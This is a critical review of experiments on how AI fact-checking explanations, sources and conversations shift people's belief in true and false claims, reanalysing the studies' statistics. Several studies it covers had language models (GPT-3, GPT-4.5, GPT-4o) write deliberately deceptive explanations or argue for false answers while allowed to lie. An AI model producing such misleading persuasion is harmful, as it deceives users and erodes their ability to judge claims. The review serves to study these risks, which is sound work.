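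The experiment used an AI that was right half the time. If the effects on discernment stayed the same at other error rates, explanations would do more good than harm when the AI was right on more than about 69% of headlines. At that rate, the gain from explanations when the AI is right (0.22 × 0.69) is about equal to the loss when it is wrong (0.50 × 0.31).

### Do deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones?

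The paper's most striking claim is that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. This rests on a separate analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, meaning that they had not committed to it publicly before collecting data. They measured how far each rating moved after an explained verdict, whatever the direction. On false headlines, ratings moved by 0.39 points on average after honest explanations and 0.68 after deceptive ones. On true headlines, the figures were 0.54 and 0.94. (The appendix labels these two columns as news and trivia, but the number of ratings in each matches false and true headlines.)

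People who start near the truth have less room to move towards it. Suppose someone rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. An honest explanation can raise the rating by one point at most, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. If both explanations are equally persuasive and move people half of the available distance, the honest one raises the rating to 4.5 and the deceptive one lowers it to 2.5. The deceptive explanation then seems three times as persuasive because of where the person started.

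Danry and colleagues do not adjust for this, and they do not report people's average first ratings. These averages can be estimated from their other figures, assuming that first ratings were about the same whichever kind of explanation followed. The average rating can't change by more than the average size of the individual changes. After honest explanations of false headlines, the average rating was 1.61 and the average size of the changes was 0.39, so first ratings averaged at most 2.00. After deceptive explanations, the figures were 2.64 and 0.68, so first ratings averaged at least 1.96. The same reasoning puts the average first rating of true headlines between 3.23 and 3.30. The table below uses the midpoints of these ranges.

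| | Room to move | Average move | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest explanation | 0.98 | 0.39 | 40% |
| False headline, deceptive explanation | 3.02 | 0.68 | 23% |
| True headline, honest explanation | 1.73 | 0.54 | 31% |
| True headline, deceptive explanation | 2.27 | 0.94 | 41% |

Once shifts in belief were divided by how far ratings could still move, honest explanations were more persuasive on false headlines and deceptive ones were more persuasive on true headlines. This is only one way to adjust, and averages don't show which people started at the end of the scale. Still, the paper does not rule out that limited room to move on the scale explains much of the difference in persuasiveness, and on false headlines it could explain all of it.

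These changes in belief include the effect of the verdict, so the effect of the explanation is the further change beyond what a verdict alone produced. With a correct verdict alone, belief in false headlines was 1.68, which is 0.68 above the bottom of the scale, and adding an explanation lowered it by 0.07, or about a tenth of that distance. With a wrong verdict alone, belief was 2.39, which is 2.61 below the top, and adding an explanation raised it by 0.25, also about a tenth. On true headlines, honest explanations moved belief 11% of the remaining distance and deceptive ones moved it 16%. Relative to the remaining distance, GPT-3's honest and deceptive explanations therefore seem to have had roughly similar effects.

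In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory, with an average belief of 55 out of 100. They found that conversations with GPT-4o raised and lowered belief by similar amounts.

The same group's first headline experiment had also found no general advantage for deception. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just As Convincing As Honest*, had 128 people judge 14 headlines before and after reading an explanation. They scored each rating by how close it was to the truth:

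| | Before | After honest explanation | After deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |

In the earlier experiment, explanations arguing that a headline was true moved people further than those arguing it was false. Deceptive explanations moved people 37 points on false headlines and 11 on true ones, while honest explanations moved them 17 and 31 points. Both types averaged about 24 points across the two kinds of headline. In the later experiment, arguments that a headline was false were more persuasive, in that they moved people a larger share of the distance they could have moved. One study used 14 headlines and the other 28, so these patterns may depend on the particular texts.

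The 2022 study had no group that saw verdicts alone, so its results can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the verdicts. It tested whether the source mattered by attributing the explanations to a human fact-checker for some people and to an AI for others. Accuracy was 56.1% with the human label and 57.6% with the AI label, a difference well within the range of chance, and people trusted the two sources about equally.

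### The same test with trivia

The 2024 preprint reports 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings. These totals cover the same headline experiment plus a second one on trivia, not a larger replication. Participants in the trivia experiment judged claims such as that a cross between a horse and a zebra is a "hobra" (it is a zorse).

Here, deceptive explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the wrong verdict. The regression table implies the following averages:

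| | False trivia | True trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict alone | 2.29 | 3.81 |
| Wrong verdict alone | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| Wrong verdict, explained | 3.47 | 2.25 |

Wrong verdicts without explanations had a larger effect on trivia than on headlines, raising belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.38. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about trivia because less is at stake and they care less about it. People may also have known too little to judge many of the statements, so a verdict alone was enough to convince them. They did rate themselves as less knowledgeable about the false trivia than about the false headlines (2.25 versus 2.71 out of 5).

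The null result counts against the idea that deceptive explanations always make wrong advice more convincing. It is clearest for false statements, where the explanations changed the average by only 0.01. The two experiments may not differ much for true statements, where the drop of 0.18 is not much smaller than the 0.25 for headlines.

### Explanations that do not support their verdict

A logically valid argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false premise, so to catch a valid deceptive explanation, a reader must know or find out that one of its premises is false. Careful reading can expose the flaw in an invalid explanation without outside knowledge. If people reject invalid explanations, they have some defence against deception even on topics they know nothing about.

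Danry and colleagues report that people believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid (−0.35, p = 0.02). Logical validity made no significant difference to belief in true headlines. The researchers conclude that teaching people to recognise bad logic could make them more resistant to deceptive explanations.

The −0.35 is another interaction term. The implied average belief in false headlines was 2.58 with valid deceptive explanations and 2.35 with invalid ones, a difference of 0.23. The other 0.12 comes from honest explanations, which lowered belief in false headlines slightly less when the explanations were invalid. For true headlines, the averages were 2.48 with valid deceptive explanations and 2.46 with invalid ones.

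Many of the invalid explanations were also plainly irrelevant. For a false headline that the Biden administration had begged Donald Trump for the nuclear command codes, GPT-3 offered a complaint from the Trump campaign that Biden was hiding from his record. The researchers' summary, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), describes the invalid explanations as "unrelated to the news title". People need little training in logic to notice that. A subtle fallacy in a relevant argument would be harder to spot, and success with irrelevant explanations is little evidence that people could do it.

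The comparison also depends on very few texts. Valid and invalid explanations were equally common overall, but only four of the 11 false headlines had a valid deceptive explanation. The other seven included a report that former vice-president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. People might find this less believable than an offer from Musk to buy Facebook, whatever explanation came with it.

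According to the paper, the regression covers only people who saw explanations, which would make 6,000 ratings, but the table lists 11,780, the total for all participants. The averages also fit the larger number. For true headlines with wrong verdicts, they come to 2.47 overall, which is closer to the 2.48 for all participants than to the 2.36 for those who saw explanations. If the analysis did include people who saw only verdicts, their ratings can't reflect the logic of explanations they never read, and the −0.35 partly measures differences between headlines.

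An analysis in the 2024 preprint is consistent with the validity result but adds little independent support, because it uses the same 11 false headlines. GPT-4 estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely the public would be to think that the statements in a deceptive explanation supported its verdict. Higher scores were associated with more belief in false headlines (1.26 points across the full range, p < 0.001). For true headlines, the text reports an effect of −1.36, but this too is an interaction term, and the net effect is only about −0.10.

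### Reflection, trust and self-rated knowledge

Earlier research found that people who score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test are better at telling true news from false. Each question on the test has an intuitive but wrong answer, so the test measures whether people stop to think. Danry and colleagues gave each participant three such questions and found no significant evidence that higher scores protected people from wrong verdicts or deceptive explanations.

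This is weak evidence that reflection doesn't help. For explanations of false headlines, scoring one standard deviation higher on reflection was associated with an estimated 0.13 points more extra belief, with a margin of error from about −0.05 to 0.31. The upper end is nearly as large as the interaction of 0.32 between wrong verdicts and explanations. Three questions are also a crude measure of reflection. The researchers suggest that people may defer to an AI fact-checker instead of reflecting, or that reflective people were already doing as well as they could.

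People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its wrong verdicts when it gave no explanation, but adding explanations did not significantly strengthen this link. The researchers measured trust after the task, so people may have reported more trust because they had agreed with the AI.

The result for knowledge is easy to misread. The paper suggests that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a headline may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations. Its regression implies these averages for false headlines, where "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the mean:

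| Self-rated knowledge | Wrong verdict alone | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.26 | 2.60 |
| Low | 2.58 | 2.70 |

Deceptive explanations swayed people with high self-rated knowledge more than others, by 0.34 points compared with 0.12. These people had been better at resisting wrong verdicts given without explanations. The explanations removed most of that advantage but did not leave them believing false headlines more than others did.

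The researchers suggest overconfidence as one possible reason. Another is that people rated their knowledge of each headline after seeing the AI's feedback, and reading a detailed explanation may have made those who believed it feel better informed. An objective test of knowledge before the task would distinguish between these two possibilities.

### A chatbot's ordinary fact-checks

An AI can give a wrong verdict without being told to. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used fact-checks that ChatGPT 3.5 gave when asked only whether a headline was likely to be true. In the study, 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it.

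ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines but few of the true ones:

| ChatGPT's judgement | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

DeVerna and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the fact-checks on discernment in their main, preregistered test, although the paper's title says that such information "can decrease" it. They measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. It was 4.5 points lower among people who saw the fact-checks than among those who saw only headlines (p = 0.61). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of one, so the result is compatible with moderate harm but hardly any benefit. Discernment about what to share also stayed about the same.

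The harm in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that splits the headlines by ChatGPT's judgement. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points (p < 0.001) when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points (p = 0.03) when it was unsure about them. The first figure is an average over four headlines and the second over two, so both are weak evidence about other headlines. The analysis also found a benefit, as people were 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called true.

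The rise in belief after "unsure" answers could reflect a sensible inference rather than a mistake. ChatGPT labeled nearly all the false headlines false, and 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. Someone who noticed that it usually said "false" might reasonably take "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true. However, belief in the 13 true headlines did not rise significantly, so people did not apply this rule consistently, if they used it at all.

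People who read fact-checks written by humans scored 18 points higher on discernment about what to believe than people who saw only headlines, mostly because they believed more of the true ones. This doesn't show that people prefer human explanations, because the human fact-checks were always right and began with a clear verdict, while ChatGPT was right on 21 of 40 headlines if "unsure" counts as wrong (Berger and colleagues report an accuracy of 52%). The researchers also added the human fact-check group a year later, at the request of reviewers, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other groups.

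Another group could choose whether to see each of ChatGPT's fact-checks. When they chose to, they were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact-checks may not have caused this, because people may have checked headlines they already believed and then ignored the answer. Overall, this group's discernment was almost the same as without fact-checks.

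No group of participants saw ChatGPT's judgements without its reasons, so only the experiments by Danry and colleagues show the effect of the explanation itself. In both lines of work, people believed true headlines less when an AI wrongly called them false.

### Curated texts and newer models

Danry and colleagues filtered GPT-3's output to test deceptive explanations at their best. A propagandist might filter the output too, but someone who asks a chatbot a question gets its first answer, unfiltered. The effect of 0.25 points therefore applies only to the selected texts and doesn't measure how misleading GPT-3's explanations were on average. Some of the selected texts were still clumsy, so a skilled writer or a stronger model could probably produce more persuasive ones.

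Both lines of work used models that are now very old. GPT-3 could neither search for sources nor answer follow-up questions in this set-up, and ChatGPT 3.5 gave uncertain verdicts on many true headlines, possibly because they described events too recent for its training data. DeVerna calls the version he tested "now outdated" in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. A newer model may make fewer mistakes and refuse to argue for some falsehoods. GPT-5.2 almost always refused when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories. Neither change would make people better at recognising the wrong explanations that remain.

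*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a more recent model and found more benefit. In the study, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, discussed each headline with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and then rated their trust again. The chatbot searched the web, gave a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and supported it with a short explanation and sources. The researchers slanted the chatbot to the left or right through its instructions and the news sites it could search.

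Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines from the participant's opposing side, where a chatbot that also leaned to that side raised trust less. But trust also shifted significantly when the chatbot was wrong or could not reach a verdict. This fits the pattern with ChatGPT 3.5, except that He et al. found an overall benefit.

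The experiment compares each person's ratings before and after the conversation. Rating a headline twice can itself change the rating, but it is unlikely to push ratings of true and false headlines in opposite directions. A bigger limitation is that everyone who used the chatbot received a verdict, an explanation and links together, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made people follow GPT-5.1 more than a verdict alone would.

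## Fact-checking with a chatbot's explanation or with the evidence itself

Someone who doubts a claim can read the evidence or ask a chatbot to read it and explain the answer. Asking the chatbot is quicker, but its explanation may leave out the material that would expose a mistake. If the chatbot overlooks a sentence in an encyclopedia article, its explanation won't mention that sentence, and a person who reads only the explanation can't notice the omission.

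*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these two ways of fact-checking on 200 claims, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a data set of claims that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia articles to fool other people. Checking each claim took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that Neptune has been visited by only one spacecraft and has more than 13 moons.

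Eighty people each judged 20 claims, in five groups of 16 that saw different help:

- *No help*: the claim alone.
- *Passages*: the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant, averaging 188 words each.
- *Explanation*: a short paragraph in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) called the claim true or false and gave its reasons.
- *Explanation and passages*: both of these, with citations from one to the other.
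- *Contrastive explanation*: two ChatGPT paragraphs side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, so the second and third groups differed in whether people read those paragraphs or ChatGPT's explanations. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

| | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | All claims | Minutes per claim |
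|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% | 59% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | about 77% | 2.7 |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% | about 69% | – |

The first three columns show how often people judged the claims correctly. The two approximate figures are calculated from the split results.

People with explanations were as accurate overall as people with passages and took less than half the time. They were eight points more accurate when ChatGPT was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, people would be more accurate with explanations than with passages whenever the chatbot was right on more than about 70% of claims. A current model would probably be right well above that rate, but its remaining errors could mislead people and might be harder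 to spot than those of GPT-3.5.

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanations also did worse than people with no help. Si and colleagues call this drop significant, but the evidence is weak. The reported averages and spread give a p-value of about 0.05 in a one-sided test and 0.10 in a two-sided test, and each person saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT got wrong. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation, so the verdict alone may have caused much of the drop.

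### How people caught ChatGPT's errors

Participants also wrote down how they had decided. When people who saw only an explanation correctly rejected it, 41% of their comments pointed to a contradiction inside it. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. People who also had the passages caught errors mainly by reading them (64%) and seldom mentioned contradictions (16%). This supports the idea that an explanation leaves out material people need, because those without the passages depended on ChatGPT contradicting itself.

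But giving people the passages did not fully undo the harm. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both its explanation and the passages were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people with only the passages. The people with both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they probably did read the passages. The groups were small, so the 11-point difference could be due to chance, or the wrong verdict may have influenced how people read the evidence.

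The passages helped little on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. People who read them were 54% accurate, compared with 49% for people with no help and 50% for guessing. The reported figures imply that the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 32 of these 44 claims, but many readers missed it, as ChatGPT had. People given passages benefited mostly from not seeing a wrong verdict.

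Si and colleagues conclude that explanations add nothing to passages. That may be too strong, because the group that saw both had the highest overall accuracy. It led the group that saw only passages by about four points, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to confirm or rule out.

### Arguing both sides

A contrastive explanation gives arguments both for and against a claim, and is meant to supply some of what a one-sided explanation leaves out. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third when arguing for the claim, but correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. Someone who reads both arguments learns that the ranking is in dispute, but has no source passage to check it against.

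Showing people the two arguments instead of a single explanation raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's own verdict was wrong (p = 0.009) but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right (p = 0.008). Because ChatGPT was right much more often than wrong, overall accuracy fell by about five percentage points. At these rates, a single explanation gives higher accuracy whenever the chatbot is right on more than 60% of claims. Palod and colleagues found a similar trade-off with arguments for and against answers to exam problems.

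Adding the second argument does not seem to have made people any better at telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones, according to a rough signal-detection estimate. People who saw a single explanation gave ChatGPT's answer on 87% of the claims it got right and 65% of those it got wrong, for a sensitivity (d′) of 0.74. People who saw both arguments did so on 73% and 44%, for a d′ of 0.76. The response bias (c) moved from −0.76 to −0.23, so the main change was a weaker tendency to side with ChatGPT, which is unsurprising because people no longer knew which side it favoured. Sensitivity was somewhat higher with passages (0.91) and with passages plus an explanation (0.95), though all these estimates come from only 16 people per group.

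People said in 42% of their comments that they had chosen the stronger of the two arguments, which works only if ChatGPT argues better for the correct answer. In another 27%, they noticed that both arguments supported the same answer, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it had been given. That failure suggested to readers that the side was weak. Readers might not get that clue from a newer model that can argue fluently for any side.

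### Explanations that point in opposite directions

Explanations can also conflict when nobody has asked for both sides. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o explain claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated true or false. *Content* explanations covered a claim's wording, such as emotional or absolute language. *Social* explanations covered who had made the claim and where, including the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy. The researchers called the two explanations aligned when they supported the same verdict and misaligned when they didn't.

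One true claim was that no city in New York State could quarantine itself without the state's approval. GPT-4o's content explanation cited the absolute "No" as a sign of oversimplification, while its social explanation was based on the speaker, Governor Andrew Cuomo, who could be expected to know the rules. Neither explanation included evidence about quarantine law.

In the first experiment, 213 people each judged eight claims about COVID-19. Participants saw no separate verdict from the AI, so the experiment measured their accuracy and not their reliance on advice.

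| | Accuracy | Usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 58% | – |
| Content only | 73% | 4.4 |
| Social only | 71% | 4.6 |
| Both, aligned | 85% | 5.7 |
| Both, misaligned | 61% | 4.8 |

Misaligned explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over no explanation (p = 0.24), yet people rated them more useful than either kind alone.

Gong and colleagues recommend aligned explanations, but two explanations can agree and both be wrong. They don't report how often the explanations that participants saw were right. In the aligned group, the average and spread of the scores imply that 33 of the 41 people got seven of the eight claims right and the other eight people got six. Such uniform scores suggest that people mostly followed the explanations, and that the explanations were right on about seven claims. According to a footnote, GPT-4o's verdicts on the larger pool of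 claims were right only 44% of the time when its explanations agreed and 87% of the time when they disagreed. If those figures are correct, agreement between the explanations was a bad reason to believe them.

The second experiment had 231 participants, who saw one explanation after the other. With misaligned explanations, people judged 32–35% of COVID-19 claims and 22–29% of political claims correctly, depending on which explanation came first. The control group, which saw no explanations, scored 48% and 56%. Accuracy was therefore far lower with misaligned explanations, though Gong and colleagues write that these failed to improve it and left the control group out of their statistical tests. When two explanations conflict, one must point to the right answer, so picking at random would score 50%. People evidently sided with the wrong one most of the time, and the researchers do not explain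 why.

Some participants wrote that the conflict made them think harder, while others said it confirmed what they already believed. One participant still found a claim hard to trust because of "the lack of concrete evidence". The contrastive explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment at least differed on facts that a reader could look up, such as Torre's ranking.

### Sources and contradictions in a chatbot's answer

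Many chatbots now add links to their answers so that people can check the explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations separately. They had 308 American adults answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (it doesn't). For each question, people saw an answer from "Theta", an invented chatbot that was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. ChatGPT had written the explanations, and the links came from the AI search engine Perplexity. The researchers checked the linked pages and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate.

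| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. When answers were shown alone, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

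Kim and colleagues report that explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about five, with no significant difference between the two increases. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Sources therefore improved discernment, while explanations mainly made people more willing to agree with the chatbot.

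Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%, almost the rate for answers shown alone. It also raised acceptance of right answers, so the combination would still produce more correct answers than sources alone if the chatbot were right more than about 57% of the time.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). Nineteen participants mentioned contradictions as a reason for rejecting an answer.

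A visible contradiction therefore helped, but seven in ten people still accepted the wrong answer. That is about the same as the rate for wrong answers without explanations (73%), so the contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation without making people more sceptical than they were with no explanation. The researchers did not insert the contradictions themselves, and the three questions that had them may have differed from the other nine in other ways. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject right answers because of one, as Cabitza and colleagues' students may have done.

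### Links that nobody opens

People can use sources to catch an error only if they read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Across all answers with links, people opened at least one link 26% of the time. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, even though the linked pages were mostly accurate. Those who did not open a link answered correctly 24% of the time. People chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

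When the chatbot's wrong answers came with links, people opened one only 28% of the time, but the links still affected how they saw the answers. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated how well the chatbot justified its wrong answers at 2.8 when the answer stood alone and 3.9 when it had links. Their confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.9 to 5.4. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Links can therefore reassure people who don't open them, partly like the empty reasons in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app.

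How often people open sources depends on the setting. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call, and they checked its sources 64% of the time. They knew a researcher was watching, which may have led them to check more often.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach by putting it in the same window as the AI's verdict. They had 208 people assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a verdict from Qwen2.5, an open language model, and its certainty as a percentage. They could click on two boxes to read the documents behind the verdict. One group saw no further explanation, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's level of certainty. The verdict was right on half of the claims.

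All but three people opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. People reported basing their decision on the evidence 68% of the time, more than on anything else. But explanations reduced how much they read. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who saw explanations. This is further evidence that people substitute explanations for some of their own reading.

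Reading less did not measurably change how often they relied on wrong verdicts:

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 36% | 39% | 32% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts (p = 0.16), whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence and the explanations refer to it. But they designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed an increase in acceptance of wrong answers like the one Kim and colleagues found, which was about five points.

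The experiment also can't show whether the evidence itself reduced overreliance, because every group had it. People used only 36% of wrong verdicts, far fewer than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but here they could reject a wrong verdict without knowing the right answer, because the alternative to using it was doing "more research". In early trials, the researchers had asked whether each claim was true or false, but they changed the question because participants concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this study and adds no second experiment on evidence.

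### Sources that do not support the answer

People may open a source and find that it doesn't support the chatbot's answer. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation of AI search engines that often found statements their sources did not support, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. Current systems may make these errors less often. In the think-aloud study, one participant rightly became less confident after finding that some links were broken or irrelevant. Someone who had not clicked the links would have missed these problems, and might have found the answer more credible because it included links.

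Neither Kim and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues tested sources that were fake or failed to support the answer. The nearest evidence comes from Si and colleagues, whose search program missed some of the necessary information for 18.5% of the claims. On those claims, people given the passages were much less accurate, and ChatGPT's own accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. A reader and a chatbot that depend on the same incomplete search can therefore both be wrong, and comparing the explanation with the passages won't reveal what the search missed.

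Readers can also struggle to judge a source's quality. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that familiar ones would not sway participants, and told them to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Many complained that they could not fully trust evidence without knowing where it came from. Some looked for other signs of quality, most often the presence of statistics. A chatbot that quotes selectively from a document full of figures could mislead such readers even if they open the document.

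## Conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

Most of the explanations in the experiments so far were fixed texts. A chatbot can answer objections and try a second argument when the first fails. According to a review of earlier work in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), such exchanges can lead people to rely on an AI more appropriately than fixed explanations do, but can also lead them to follow it when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who talk to the same chatbot repeatedly learn how far to trust it.

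### Five conversations with one advisor

The researchers wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants first answered all 30 alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They got about half right, no better than guessing.

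Each participant then had five short text conversations with an AI assistant, each about one of the questions, and answered that question again afterwards. The first four conversations, which gave the assistant a track record, covered two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly. A *helpful* assistant argued for the right answer in all four conversations, a *mixed* one in two and an *unhelpful* one in none. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued against the participant's first answer, whatever its track record.

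The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and never change sides, and it was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct, and they were not allowed to look anything up. The results may not hold for an assistant that makes honest mistakes rather than trying to mislead.

Jones and colleagues measured whether people adopted the assistant's answer and how far their confidence moved towards it, on a scale from −100 (complete confidence in one answer) to +100 (complete confidence in the other). They halved the changes in confidence to make them comparable with other studies. For example, someone who starts at 20 in favour of their own answer and ends at 76 in favour of the assistant's has moved 96 points, which counts as 48.

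### What feedback changed

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates learned the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 went through the same procedure without this feedback. The table shows how many people adopted the assistant's answer to the last question, with the average change in confidence in brackets.

| Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
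| Helpful | 95% (48 points) | 90% (46 points) |
| Mixed | 80% (30 points) | 88% (43 points) |
| Unhelpful | 61% (19 points) | 89% (45 points) |

With feedback, people followed the helpful assistant significantly more than the unhelpful one. But most still adopted the unhelpful assistant's answer just after it had been wrong four times out of four, a record that should have led them to keep their own answer.

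The 61% partly reflects the choice of question. In these two experiments, the last question was the one the person had been least sure about, among either those they had answered correctly or those they had got wrong. Average confidence on it was 21 out of 100 in the first experiment. The researchers estimate that about 40% of people would have switched answers by chance, because someone who is guessing may well guess differently the second time. The unhelpful assistant did significantly better than that (p = 0.007), but only by about 20 points. On the earlier questions, where people felt sure of their answers, its success rate had fallen from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

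When people received no feedback, they followed an assistant that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right.

The choice of questions also helps explain this null result. Every assistant agreed with the person on two of the first four questions and disagreed on two. The person felt sure about all four but was wrong about half of them. Without feedback, a helpful assistant and an unhelpful one therefore looked much the same, since each contradicted two firm beliefs. Jones and colleagues chose the questions this way because earlier experiments had found that people can judge an advisor by whether it confidently agrees with them. On everyday topics, where people's firm beliefs are more often right, an assistant that was always wrong would keep contradicting things they knew. The result shows that people don't learn from an assistant's track record when their own knowledge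 is too unreliable to judge it.

Participants did learn something from the conversations. When an assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was helpful and 53% if it was unhelpful. They also estimated afterwards that the unhelpful assistant had been wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a 1 to 7 scale). Yet they followed both equally often on the last question. They seem to have rejected some false claims without concluding that the assistant making them was unreliable.

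The changes in confidence are much larger than in most research on persuasion by AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations about political issues shifted people's views by 9.4 points on average. People probably have firmer views on politics than on canoes. The assistant also always disagreed with the students on the last question, which left more room for their confidence to move. The students received course credit but no reward for correct answers, so they had little reason to resist.

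### What argument adds to a bare answer

Experiment 3 compared conversations to advice alone. Half of the 420 undergraduates talked to the assistant as before. The others saw a single message for each question, which presented one answer as correct without giving reasons. Unlike the first two experiments, this one also randomly assigned whether people received feedback.

The researchers made the last question much harder for the assistant. They now used the question that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 out of 100 on average), so the assistant always argued for a false answer. They estimated that fewer than 3% of people would have switched by chance. The table shows how many adopted the false answer.

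| | Conversation | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, helpful record | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, unhelpful record | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, helpful record | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, unhelpful record | 48% | 16% |

The main figures in the paper's abstract come from the first column. The abstract reports that without feedback, people "continue to be persuaded 48% of the time" by an unhelpful model, compared with 38% for a helpful one. These percentages cover only the last question of this experiment, for people who had conversations and no feedback, and are not averages over all five conversations. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). In Experiment 2, where people were unsure of their answers, the corresponding figures were 89% and 90%.

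Overall, 42% of people adopted the false answer after a conversation and 17% after a bare statement of it (p < 0.001). Fixed explanations have usually had a much smaller effect. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five points.

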